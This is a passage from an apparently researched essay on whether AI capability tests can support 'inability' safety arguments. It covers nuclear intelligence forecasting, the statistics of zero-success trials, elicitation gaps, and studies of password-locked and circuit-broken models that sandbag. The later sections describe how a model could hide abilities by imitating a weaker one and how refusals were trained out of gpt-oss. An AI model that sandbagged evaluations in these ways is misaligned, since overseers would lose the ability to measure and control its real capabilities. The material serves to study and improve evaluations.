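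He judges assessments against what scholars now accept about each programme. In the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, he does this for Israel, which has never admitted to having nuclear weapons. The United States discovered the nuclear complex at Dimona only in late 1960, more than five years after Israel had secretly committed to the programme. West German intelligence did worse, and was still looking for proof of operational weapons in 1985. East Germany's Ministry for State Security relied partly on Western government sources, while the country's military intelligence service announced in 1988 that Israel had exactly 20 warheads. East Germany had fewer resources and bad relations with Israel, so its analysts had much less information. The standard he uses is imperfect, since what scholars accept about a secret programme can change as more documents come out.

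Agencies were more accurate where international inspectors were at work, even though the inspectors checked only declared sites. They were less accurate where a programme was large or relied on imports. Most of their errors were underestimates of how advanced a country was, and since the 1960s these had been ten times as common as overestimates.

Other researchers, however, have found more overestimates than underestimates. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, examined 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated their programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly. According to Koch, in *Weapons grade*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery in 2010 counted overestimates in nine of 16 countries, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. He thought that existing policy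 often distorted the analysis, citing warnings about North Korea that became more ominous as Washington's relations with it worsened. A 2014 study of country estimates by Montgomery and Adam Mount also concluded that overestimation was the rule.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of cases. Montgomery counted only countries thought to have pursued a bomb, which leaves out correct judgements that other countries were not pursuing one. An agency can be right in nine estimates out of ten and still misjudge most of the serious programmes. But the choice of cases does not explain why the two studies find errors in opposite directions. Bollfrass says the United States underestimated North Korea, but Montgomery lists it as an overestimate.

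### Predicting the bomb from the ability to build it

Schneider (2020), in *Predicting Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, compared what happened with the firm predictions in the 12 declassified American assessments of the worldwide spread of nuclear weapons, written between 1957 and 1991. The analysts never got every country right. They greatly overestimated how many states would pursue or acquire the bomb in eight assessments, slightly underestimated it in three, and made errors that cancelled out in one.

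| Study | What it scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | 199 American judgements of intention, 1957–66 | Close to 80% correct |
| Good Authority (Bollfrass) | American, British and German estimates of foreign programmes | American and British well over 90% correct, continental European about half |
| Koch (Montgomery) | American estimates of 16 suspected programmes | Nine overestimated |
| Schneider | 12 American assessments of worldwide spread, 1957–91 | Eight far too high, three slightly too low |

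Schneider's explanation is that analysts relied too heavily on capability. They could count reactors and engineers but seldom had good evidence of what a government wanted, so they treated the ability to build a bomb as a sign that the government would build one. They also underestimated how hard it is to run a weapons programme, even with all the equipment in place. Between 40 and 50 countries are now thought capable of developing nuclear weapons. About 35 have at some point taken steps towards them, and ten have acquired them.

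The agencies themselves reached a similar diagnosis in 1985, when the National Intelligence Council, which approves the joint estimates, reviewed why recent ones had been so far off. It found that analysts had made "straight-line projections" from a country's technical progress, which gave the spread of the bomb "an air of technological inevitability". In 1982, for instance, they had judged that a plant in Argentina was useful in practice only for making nuclear explosives, which Argentina never sought. Analysts did better when they knew more about a country's intentions. By 1960 they had good access to West Germany and Sweden, and they correctly forecast that neither was likely to build a bomb, although both were becoming more able to.

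Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, found that independent experts were even more pessimistic than the intelligence estimates, and that nuclear weapons spread more slowly than most experts expected. In 1963, President Kennedy warned of as many as 25 nuclear states (Institute for International Science and Technology Policy, *The Next 50 Years of Nuclear Proliferation*, 2019), but there are nine today. Warnings can prompt action that prevents what they predict, and alarm about nuclear weapons did lead the United States to press for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Schneider says that his result holds after allowing for this effect.

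Scoring also depends on how the predicted outcome is defined. Miller's appendix marks 15 of 18 judgements about India as correct, while Schneider treats India as the country that analysts repeatedly overestimated in the 1960s. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but in Schneider's view that fell well short of having a weapon. A prediction that India would get "the bomb" could therefore be scored as right or wrong. The same dispute could arise over an AI model that completes most of an attack, unless the safety case defines in advance how much of the attack would count.

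The record of overprediction does not refute inability arguments. Ability is poor evidence that a country will build a bomb, because it may choose not to, but a country that lacks the ability will not build one, whatever it wants. The nuclear record therefore gives a developer some reason to doubt forecasts of disaster that rest only on a model's test scores, but no extra support for the claim that the model lacks an ability.

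The mistake about Iraq in 2002 was different because analysts misjudged ability itself. In October of that year, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The journalist Gareth Porter blames a climate among policymakers in which everyone assumed the programmes existed. An official commission reported in 2005 that the agencies knew "disturbingly little" about the nuclear work of many dangerous states, as quoted by the Jewish World Review.

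Iraq had hidden a huge programme before 1991, so it was reasonable to suspect that it was hiding another. But an analyst who expects concealment can treat an empty building as evidence of concealment, and then no inspection can show that a country has nothing. Thorne's advice after 1991 not to discount any possibility makes analysts less likely to miss a programme but more likely to make this mistake.

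Whether a false alarm or a missed threat is worse depends on the decision. Joshua Rovner, a reviewer in Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable*, notes that a false alarm about a German bomb did the United States little harm during the Second World War, while missing a real one could have been catastrophic. In 2003, however, a false alarm helped to start the Iraq War. A developer bears the expense of unneeded safeguards or a delayed release if it wrongly concludes that its model is dangerous, but other people bear much of the harm if it wrongly concludes that the model is safe. Its incentives are therefore a poor guide to how cautious it should be.

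### Aum Shinrikyo

Most people who might misuse an AI system lack the laboratories and budgets that states have. The best-documented case of a private group attempting mass murder with unconventional weapons is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should hasten the end of the world. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) studied the cult's weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*, based on interviews and correspondence with its former leaders.

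Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, drawing on the study, reports that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a physician. In the early 1990s members repeatedly released what they hoped were biological weapons in and around Tokyo. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. Asahara, the cult's leader, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

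Aum Shinrikyo's chemical programme did kill people when members released a nerve agent in the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The attack fell far short of an apocalypse, and the police arrested Asahara and other leaders.

Aum's failure with biological weapons supports the view that they are harder to make than people often suppose. The group had money, qualified staff, years to work and no scruples, and still failed. Bleek thinks it faced several separate obstacles, so overcoming one would only have brought it to the next. Global Security Newswire (2011) reported that Danzig stressed the group's lack of hands-on laboratory experience.

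But Bleek attributes the failure as much to the cult's bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and a more competent group might not repeat its mistakes. Aum also responded to each failure by trying again or trying something else. An assessor who concluded in 1993 that Aum could not carry out a biological attack would have been right, at least about the Aum of that year. Had the assessor also concluded that Aum could not cause mass casualties, the underground attack would have proved that wrong within two years. Danzig and his colleagues, quoted by their publisher CNAS (2011), compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless "but some chambers are loaded".

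The 1995 attack killed 13 people. It would contradict a claim that the group cannot cause serious harm, but not a claim that it cannot kill 1,000 people, the figure in Buhl and colleagues' example of a safety objective.

Some forecasts made after the attack were poor. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes how two events together raised fears in the United States of terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Several senior public figures and political scientists then predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years. No attack on the scale they feared happened in that time.

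### How far the comparison with AI goes

Intelligence analysts and AI testers both have to judge what an actor could do in circumstances they have not observed. Their claims can be too vague to score, and acting on a forecast can remove the evidence that it was wrong. For example, if a developer says a model cannot help with an attack and also blocks requests for such help, the absence of attacks does not show that the claim was true.

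However, an AI developer testing its own model has far better access than intelligence analysts have to a foreign weapons program. In the same roundtable as Rovner, Timothy McDonnell argues that American officials could be confident Germany was not building a bomb only after Allied troops had reached its scientists and laboratories. They had no comparable access to the Soviet Union, and their estimates of its progress were badly wrong. A developer has the model from the start and can run the same task a thousand times, supply better tools or train the model further.

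But testers have that access only to the model. A state's weapons programme already includes the engineers who will build the weapon, whereas what a model can do in practice depends partly on users the testers will never meet. Some of those users will know a subject better than the testers do or build a better scaffold. The testers therefore know the model very well but, like intelligence analysts, have to guess at the rest of the system.

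Forecasts of nuclear spread were too high largely because governments that could have built a bomb decided against it. There were only a few dozen such governments, so analysts could study each one and correct their forecasts. An AI developer cannot learn the intentions of millions of users, and the restraint of nearly all of them does not protect against the few who want to do harm. The developer therefore has less reason than the nuclear analysts had to expect that a dangerous ability will go unused.

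Developers also get less chance to learn from their mistakes. Miller's analysts reassessed many of the same countries every year or two, but AI companies replace their models within months, and a lesson about one model may not apply to the next. Developers can still score their method of testing. Before a release, a developer could list harmless but difficult tasks that it believes nobody will manage with the model in the following six months, and then check which ones users complete. If users complete one task in seven, the developer will know roughly how far to trust the same method on dangerous tasks.

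## What a model's failure on a test can prove

A model that completes a task can do that task, at least under the test's conditions. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, succeed only occasionally, or need better instructions or tools. Running the test many times can reveal occasional successes, but repeated failures only put an upper limit on how often the model succeeds.

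### Zero successes in a hundred trials

Suppose a model attempts a task n times, and each attempt has the same unknown chance p of success. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, an unbroken run of failures would be a strange coincidence, so testers can rule out large values. By convention, they rule out any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out is the solution of:

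(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and medical researchers often use it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors and sees no cardiac arrests. The hospital can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 3% (2.95% by the exact formula), but it cannot conclude that there is no risk. The same bound applies to the success rate of a model that has failed a task in all 100 attempts.

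A success rate of 2.95% may sound harmless, but an actor can try more than once. The chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. At 2.95% per attempt, an actor with 50 attempts succeeds about 78% of the time, and one with 100 attempts succeeds 95% of the time. More trials bring these figures down slowly:

| Trials, all failures | Highest rate not ruled out | Actor with 10 attempts | Actor with 50 attempts | Actor with 100 attempts |
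|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3% | 14% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If every trial fails, an actor who makes as many attempts as the testers did still has a worst-case chance of 95% of succeeding at least once, regardless of the number of trials. To lower this to 5%, testers need about 58 failed trials for every attempt the actor can make, or nearly 3,000 for an actor with 50 attempts.

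These percentages are the highest success rates consistent with the test results. They are not estimates of how likely an attack is to succeed, since a model with no ability would also fail all 100 attempts.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats the trials as independent, and they may not be. If testers set a model to give its single most likely answer, 100 runs produce the same text 100 times and amount to one trial. Benchmarks have a milder form of this problem, because many of their prompts are often written from a few templates, and a model that fails on one version tends to fail on the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction, dividing the number of trials by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation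 of 0.1, 100 prompts count as about 29 independent trials, and the limit rises from 3% to roughly 10%. Kaur also warns against counting an expert's hundred attempts as a hundred trials if the expert adjusted each one based on the last. Together they are one trial, and repeating it means starting again with a different expert.

The actor's attempts may not be independent either. An average success rate of 2.95% could mean that the model always succeeds against about three targets in every hundred and never against the others. An actor with a single target would then gain nothing by trying 50 times instead of once. But an actor who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

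The actor must also be able to recognise a success. Someone with 50 answers who cannot tell which one is correct is hardly better off than someone with one answer. If errors are immediately obvious, as when a program does not run, the actor benefits from all 50 attempts.

Testers also have to recognise successes. If their grading misses half of them, the limit doubles to about 6%. When a study reports that a drug had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For AI, Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same test on a model that definitely has the ability and recording how often the test detects it. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate.

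Finally, the limit holds only for the conditions of the test. Suppose one wording of a request in 500 works half the time and the rest never work. Testers who try 100 wordings once each have a 90% chance of seeing no success, while a user who finds the right wording succeeds half the time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each of many requests would produce an unwanted answer, and found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of requests increases. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. A developer can therefore use a small test to estimate the risk at the scale of a public release, provided the later requests are of the same kind. The estimate does not cover users with better tools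 or much larger budgets.

### How many trials a claim needs

A developer can calculate in advance how many trials it needs to conclude that a model's success rate is below a chosen threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, use a one-sided statistical test. Testers assume that the true rate is at least the threshold, and they reject that assumption only if the results would be very unlikely under it. With a threshold of 1% and the usual 5% chance of error, the developer needs 299 failures in a row. With a threshold of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000.

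The developer also has to consider the test's power, which here means the chance that a model below the threshold will qualify. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% is well below a 1% threshold, but it has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials, and one success disqualifies it. A longer test can allow a few successes and still support the claim.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential version, in which testers review the evidence as they go and stop once it favours one conclusion by a preset margin. If the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average. Testers have to set the margin before they start, because if they stop whenever the results look good, they will clear too many models.

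Testing for several capabilities again raises the number of straight failures required. If a developer runs ten separate tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the model, the chance of at least one mistake can reach 40%. The simplest remedy in the paper, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests. For ten capabilities and a 1% threshold, each test needs 528 straight failures instead of 299.

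Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited negative results came from too few trials to support the policy claims based on them. The models may well have lacked the capabilities, but the trials could not show that their success rates were as low as the claims implied.

A clean record can still be strong evidence if the rate of harmful answers being tested for is high enough. Kaur asks how far a clean record on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, should shift the odds from a given rate towards half that rate. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the odds shift by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3, which is close to no evidence. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty for common harms but far too few for rare ones.

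The number of clean trials needed also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. By Kaur's calculation, a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe, and who thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, should demand at least 915 clean trials if the dangerous rate is 1%, and more than 92,000 if it is 0.01%. AdvBench tests how readily a model gives harmful answers, so refusals count in the model's favour, but the arithmetic is the same for tests of ability.

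Estimating the rate of a rare failure takes more work than setting an upper limit on it. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write that "zero is not a rate" in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. In their main example, they trained a small language model to write a line of code securely and asked how often it still wrote an insecure one. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures, and it took a few hundred thousand to establish that the training had reduced the failure rate.

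They then developed a method that needs fewer runs. It reverses the effect of the training and exaggerates the reversal until failures are common. They measured the failure rate in the altered model and extrapolated back to the normal one. With about 1,000 graded runs, they could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method requires full access to the model before and after the training. It works only for behaviour that becomes common when the training is reversed, so it cannot reveal an ability that the model never shows under any of these settings.

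### The chance that the argument is wrong

More trials reduce the uncertainty about a test score, but they do nothing for an argument that draws the wrong conclusion from the score. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is then:

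P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose that, according to an inability argument, the risk of serious harm is 1 in 10,000. Reviewers think there is a 5% chance the argument is unsound, in which case they think the risk would be 1 in 100. The total risk is 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000595, or about 6 in 10,000. More than four-fifths of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Even if further testing cut the 1 in 10,000 risk to zero, the total would still be 5 in 10,000.

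Small doubts are therefore enough to defeat ambitious safety claims. If the failure of an inability argument would mean a yearly risk of 1 in 100, a developer would have to be at least 99.999% sure of the argument to meet Buhl and colleagues' example objective of less than one in ten million. A reviewer who is only 53% sure, as in the earlier example of six premises, would put the total risk at about 48 in 10,000.

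Ord and colleagues collected evidence that serious errors are common even in careful work. One statistical estimate suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill a patient, 1–2% of doses are wrong.

Their closest parallel to a safety case is the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. A key analysis took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of one kind of planet-destroying accident was below two in a billion per year. After the accelerator had run for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that the report had wrongly counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, since nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected calculation gave an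 even lower risk, so the report's conclusion was right although its argument was faulty.

Critics made a similar point about the Large Hadron Collider. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of an error in such an estimate is far greater than that.

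An error in an argument could make a moderate risk estimate either too high or too low, but it is more likely to make a near-zero estimate too low, because almost any other value is higher. Any argument might be wrong, but Ord and colleagues say this doesn't have to rule out every activity, because a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being unsound, and either alone would keep the risk at 1 in 10,000, both fail only 0.25% of the time. The total risk in the example then falls from about 6 to just over 1 in 10,000. But a developer gains little from a second set of tests that could fail for the same reason as the first, for instance because the same team prompted the model badly in both.

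The formula's weakest part is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it in the collider case, and the 1 in 100 above is only an illustration. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding what to work on than for calculating a risk. In the example, a developer would achieve far more by having outsiders look for flaws in the argument than by running another thousand trials.

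### Lower limits and upper limits

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower limits on a model's capabilities but not upper ones. This is compatible with the rule of three, because a run of failures sets an upper limit on the success rate in only one set-up, while a safety case needs a limit that holds across all the set-ups that real actors might use. Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell whether testers have found the best set-up.

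In one test, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of a set of software weaknesses. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The first team could have repeated its test a million times and measured the 5% very precisely without learning that a better scaffold would raise it to 71%. A model may also have part of each skill a harmful task requires and get the rest from material a user supplies.

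Barnett and Thiergart make an exception in principle for human misuse, because testers then need to find only what attackers could get the model to do, not everything it could do. Testers may have an advantage over attackers, since a developer can give them versions of the model without safety training and let them train it further. The advantage disappears if attackers obtain the model's parameters. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, and that the evaluations of 2024 did not meet the exception's requirements. The exception does not cover an AI system acting for itself, which might use abilities that no human tester had discovered.

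*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) formalises the problem of a model that hides its ability. If the model can draw every distinction its evaluator can, it could in principle work out how a weaker model would answer and give the same answers. No test of behaviour can detect an exact imitation, so a safety case based on behaviour alone has to assume that the model is cooperating. However, the proof leaves open whether a given model could compute such an imitation. Pretending consistently across thousands of varied tasks is difficult, so the result is more worrying for highly capable models than for weak ones.

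Supporters of inability arguments can reply that a safety case needs only enough evidence to show that the harm is very unlikely, not proof. Some upper limits on capability do not depend on tests. Balesni and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which anyone who knows how it was built can conclude is unable to process audio. For most dangerous capabilities, nobody understands the model well enough to reason this way, but test results can still be combined with other evidence.

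*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much other evidence can add. In its example, doctors give a new X-ray contrast agent to 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. But the older agent causes such reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and it is reasonable to expect the new one to be similar. Including that expectation in the calculation lowers the limit to 0.11%.

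The tighter limit is only as reliable as the expectation behind it. A developer that bases this expectation on its previous model's record assumes that the new model is similar, even though it built the new one to be more capable. Results from easier tasks on the same model are a better source. If a harmful task has five necessary steps and the model succeeds at each 30% of the time, it should complete all five about 0.24% of the time. Testers can measure the 30% with a few dozen trials per step, but would need more than 1,200 straight failures on the whole task to set a limit of 0.24%. The multiplication is reliable only if success at one step does not make success at the next more likely, and if there is no other route to the same result.

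This kind of evidence supports an upper limit only if the model is far below the dangerous level, and a low score alone does not establish that. With the threshold of 60 and the 20-point allowance from the earlier example, GPT-4 Turbo's 5% would have looked very safe, yet the better scaffold raised it by 66 points. The model evidently had most of the skills it needed but lacked a good way to use them. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure their margin of safety in task difficulty rather than test points. A developer can show such a margin if the model also fails badly at the simple component tasks, even after testers have tried to help it. If the model does well on the components and fails only when it has to combine them, the developer has much weaker grounds for claiming inability.

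## Elicitation: whether testers get the model's full ability

An evaluation result reflects both the model and the way the testers used it. If someone else could get better performance from the same model, the difference between their result and the testers' is the elicitation gap. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% with a better scaffold is an example. An inability argument has to allow for this gap because it uses the testers' results to draw a conclusion about everyone who might use the model to do harm.

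*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the abilities a model shows from those it has. It defines a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, and a prompt is reasonable if it does not supply the ability itself. For example, testers checking whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not give it a French–English dictionary. An ability is hidden from testers if such a prompt exists but they do not know it. A safety case needs a broader definition of ability, because a real attacker can provide the dictionary or train the model further.

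### Where the gap comes from

The simplest reason testers may not get a model's full ability is a poor prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues mention earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. A tester who imitates a novice attacker too closely could therefore get weaker answers than a real novice who claims to have a doctorate.

Tests also understate a model's ability when they use low reasoning effort. Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often choose how much. A test with reasoning switched off measures a weaker system than the one an attacker can use.

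Testers may also mistake a refusal for an inability if they count refusals as wrong answers. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI was preparing to release. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the model scored zero because it refused to answer. After training that removed the refusals and added practice in biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

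Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that testers have found no prompt for, and enough of it can teach a model new ones, so testers who only write prompts don't measure either kind.

Testers also differ in skill and available time. They have to design prompts, collect training examples and work out why the model fails, and a team with a release date may stop early. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which better elicitation changed the results on some multi-step tasks much more than switching to a different model version did.

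Small losses can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine aspects of a test each retain 95% of a model's ability, the whole test captures about 63% of it (0.95⁹). If each retains 90%, the figure falls to 39%. They acknowledge that this is only an illustration, because the losses are not independent and strength in one aspect can make up for weakness in another.

### How far published tests trail the best models

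The last common cause of a gap is testing an outdated model. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how common this is in academic research. They used a language model to select, from a large database, 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested named AI models in applied fields such as medicine, law and coding. They then compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index combines results from many benchmarks and sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.

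The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap between the tested models and the best available ones grew by about four points a year. In 2025, the strongest model in about 9% of the papers was GPT-3.5 or older, although most of these papers wrote only "ChatGPT", which the analysis treated as GPT-3.5. Interpreting "ChatGPT" according to the date of the test lowers the median gap only to about nine points.

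The assumption about test dates matters more. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full text stated when the researchers ran their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model scored on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report their dates may choose better models, or the assumption may exaggerate the gap in the other papers. Both groups show a lag, but its typical size is uncertain.

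The papers also left out important settings. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers that tested a model capable of extended reasoning stated whether reasoning was on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. A claim that "AI cannot" do something may therefore be based on tests of an old model with its best features switched off.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with better models, so they cannot tell how many conclusions would change. They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, but did not find enough evidence to confirm it.

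The lag is smaller when a developer tests its own new model, though it may test a version that is not quite final, as Wallace and colleagues did. The lag affects inability arguments mainly when a safety case cites published research, for instance to show that models give novices little help. A reviewer should then ask which model the researchers used, when, and with what settings.

### Experiments with a known hidden ability

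Testers normally cannot tell how much of a model's ability they have missed. Researchers can still test an elicitation technique by building a model whose full ability they know, hiding part of that ability, and measuring how much of it the technique recovers.

Greenblatt and colleagues did this with password-locked models. They trained each model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password. Most of the models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

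Studies of this kind usually report the share of the hidden ability that a technique recovers:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 90% with the password and 10% without it, and elicitation raises the lower score to 74%, then elicitation has recovered 64 of the 80 missing points, or 80%.

Fine-tuning on good examples worked very well. On tasks that required long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, while the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password, which helps testers who would rather not train a model on dangerous material. But training on a subject outside the lock was not very effective, and testers of a real model would not know which subjects a hidden ability covers.

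The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked model improved but often remained far below its full ability, however many examples it received. They note that this weakens the conclusions from tests like Anthropic's in 2024, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude to check for dangerous capabilities. The same problem arises if a model becomes better than the human experts who write the examples.

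Testers who lack good examples but can recognise a right answer can instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training rewards the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining mistakes. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model so rarely solved a problem that there was little to reward.

A year later, *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), compared several techniques on models with hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, by Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover the abilities, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, could not. When the hidden ability was writing code, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore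 recommended it. They also introduced a harder kind of model, which combines the password lock with circuit-breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing.

Le and colleagues repeated the comparison on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice science questions. They added a new form of steering, reference-grafting, which sets a small part of the model's internal activity to the values it has when the model answers properly. They also built their own circuit-broken model.

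| How the researchers hid the ability | Technique | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Password lock, eleven models | Fine-tuning | 90–103% |
| Password lock, eleven models | Reference-grafting | 94–101% |
| Password lock, eleven models | Adding random noise to the model | 0–3% |
| Password lock plus circuit-breaking | Fine-tuning | 19% at most |
| Password lock plus circuit-breaking | Reference-grafting | None (−11%) |

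A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than it had with the password, and a negative figure means it did worse than before the attempt.

An elicitation technique can seem ineffective because testers used it poorly. Steering failed in 2025, but reference-grafting, a different version of it, worked in 2026, including on two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. It recovered 94% and 99% of the hidden ability on those two, but only 44% on a third. Anyone who had dismissed steering as ineffective in a safety case would have needed to revise it.

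The circuit-broken model is a counterexample to the premise that fine-tuning brings out whatever ability a model has. It still scored within four percentage points of the original model when given the password, but fine-tuning without the password recovered less than a fifth of the hidden ability. A team that relied on fine-tuning, the best-established technique, would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

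Grading could also mislead testers by making elicitation look far more successful than it was. When Le and colleagues scored only the choice of answer, reference-grafting seemed to recover 89% of the ability in the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. The figure fell to 35% when the model also had to write coherent text.

Reference-grafting needs a few examples of the model performing well, which testers don't have when an ability is completely hidden. When Le and colleagues obtained those examples without the password, recovery fell to about 28%. Examples from a model that had been prompted to underperform did not help unlock one trained to underperform. Fine-tuning remains the standard technique. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) describes it as a strong approach and the most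 widely adopted one.

Password-locked models are imperfect stand-ins for real ones. Researchers had deliberately trained them to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to bring back. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that a model that underperforms for its own reasons may be harder to unlock than a password-locked one. Mahran argues that stronger elicitation may not help with such a model unless the evaluator can also draw finer distinctions.

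Based on these experiments, testers who fine-tune a model on good examples of a task will probably find an ability that ordinary prompting missed, unless something in the model actively resists. If they only prompt the model, or have only poor examples, its failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. A developer could check its own testers in the same way, by giving them a locked model without the password and publishing how much of its hidden ability they recover. This would be a positive control for elicitation, like the one Kaur recommends for grading.

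### Worst-case fine-tuning of an open-weight model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure what a determined attacker could do with it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but not build an equally good model from scratch.

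OpenAI researchers first trained the larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, training it on specialist biology tasks with a web browser and on capture-the-flag puzzles for cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, a third field that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from the danger level and that further training was unlikely to change this.

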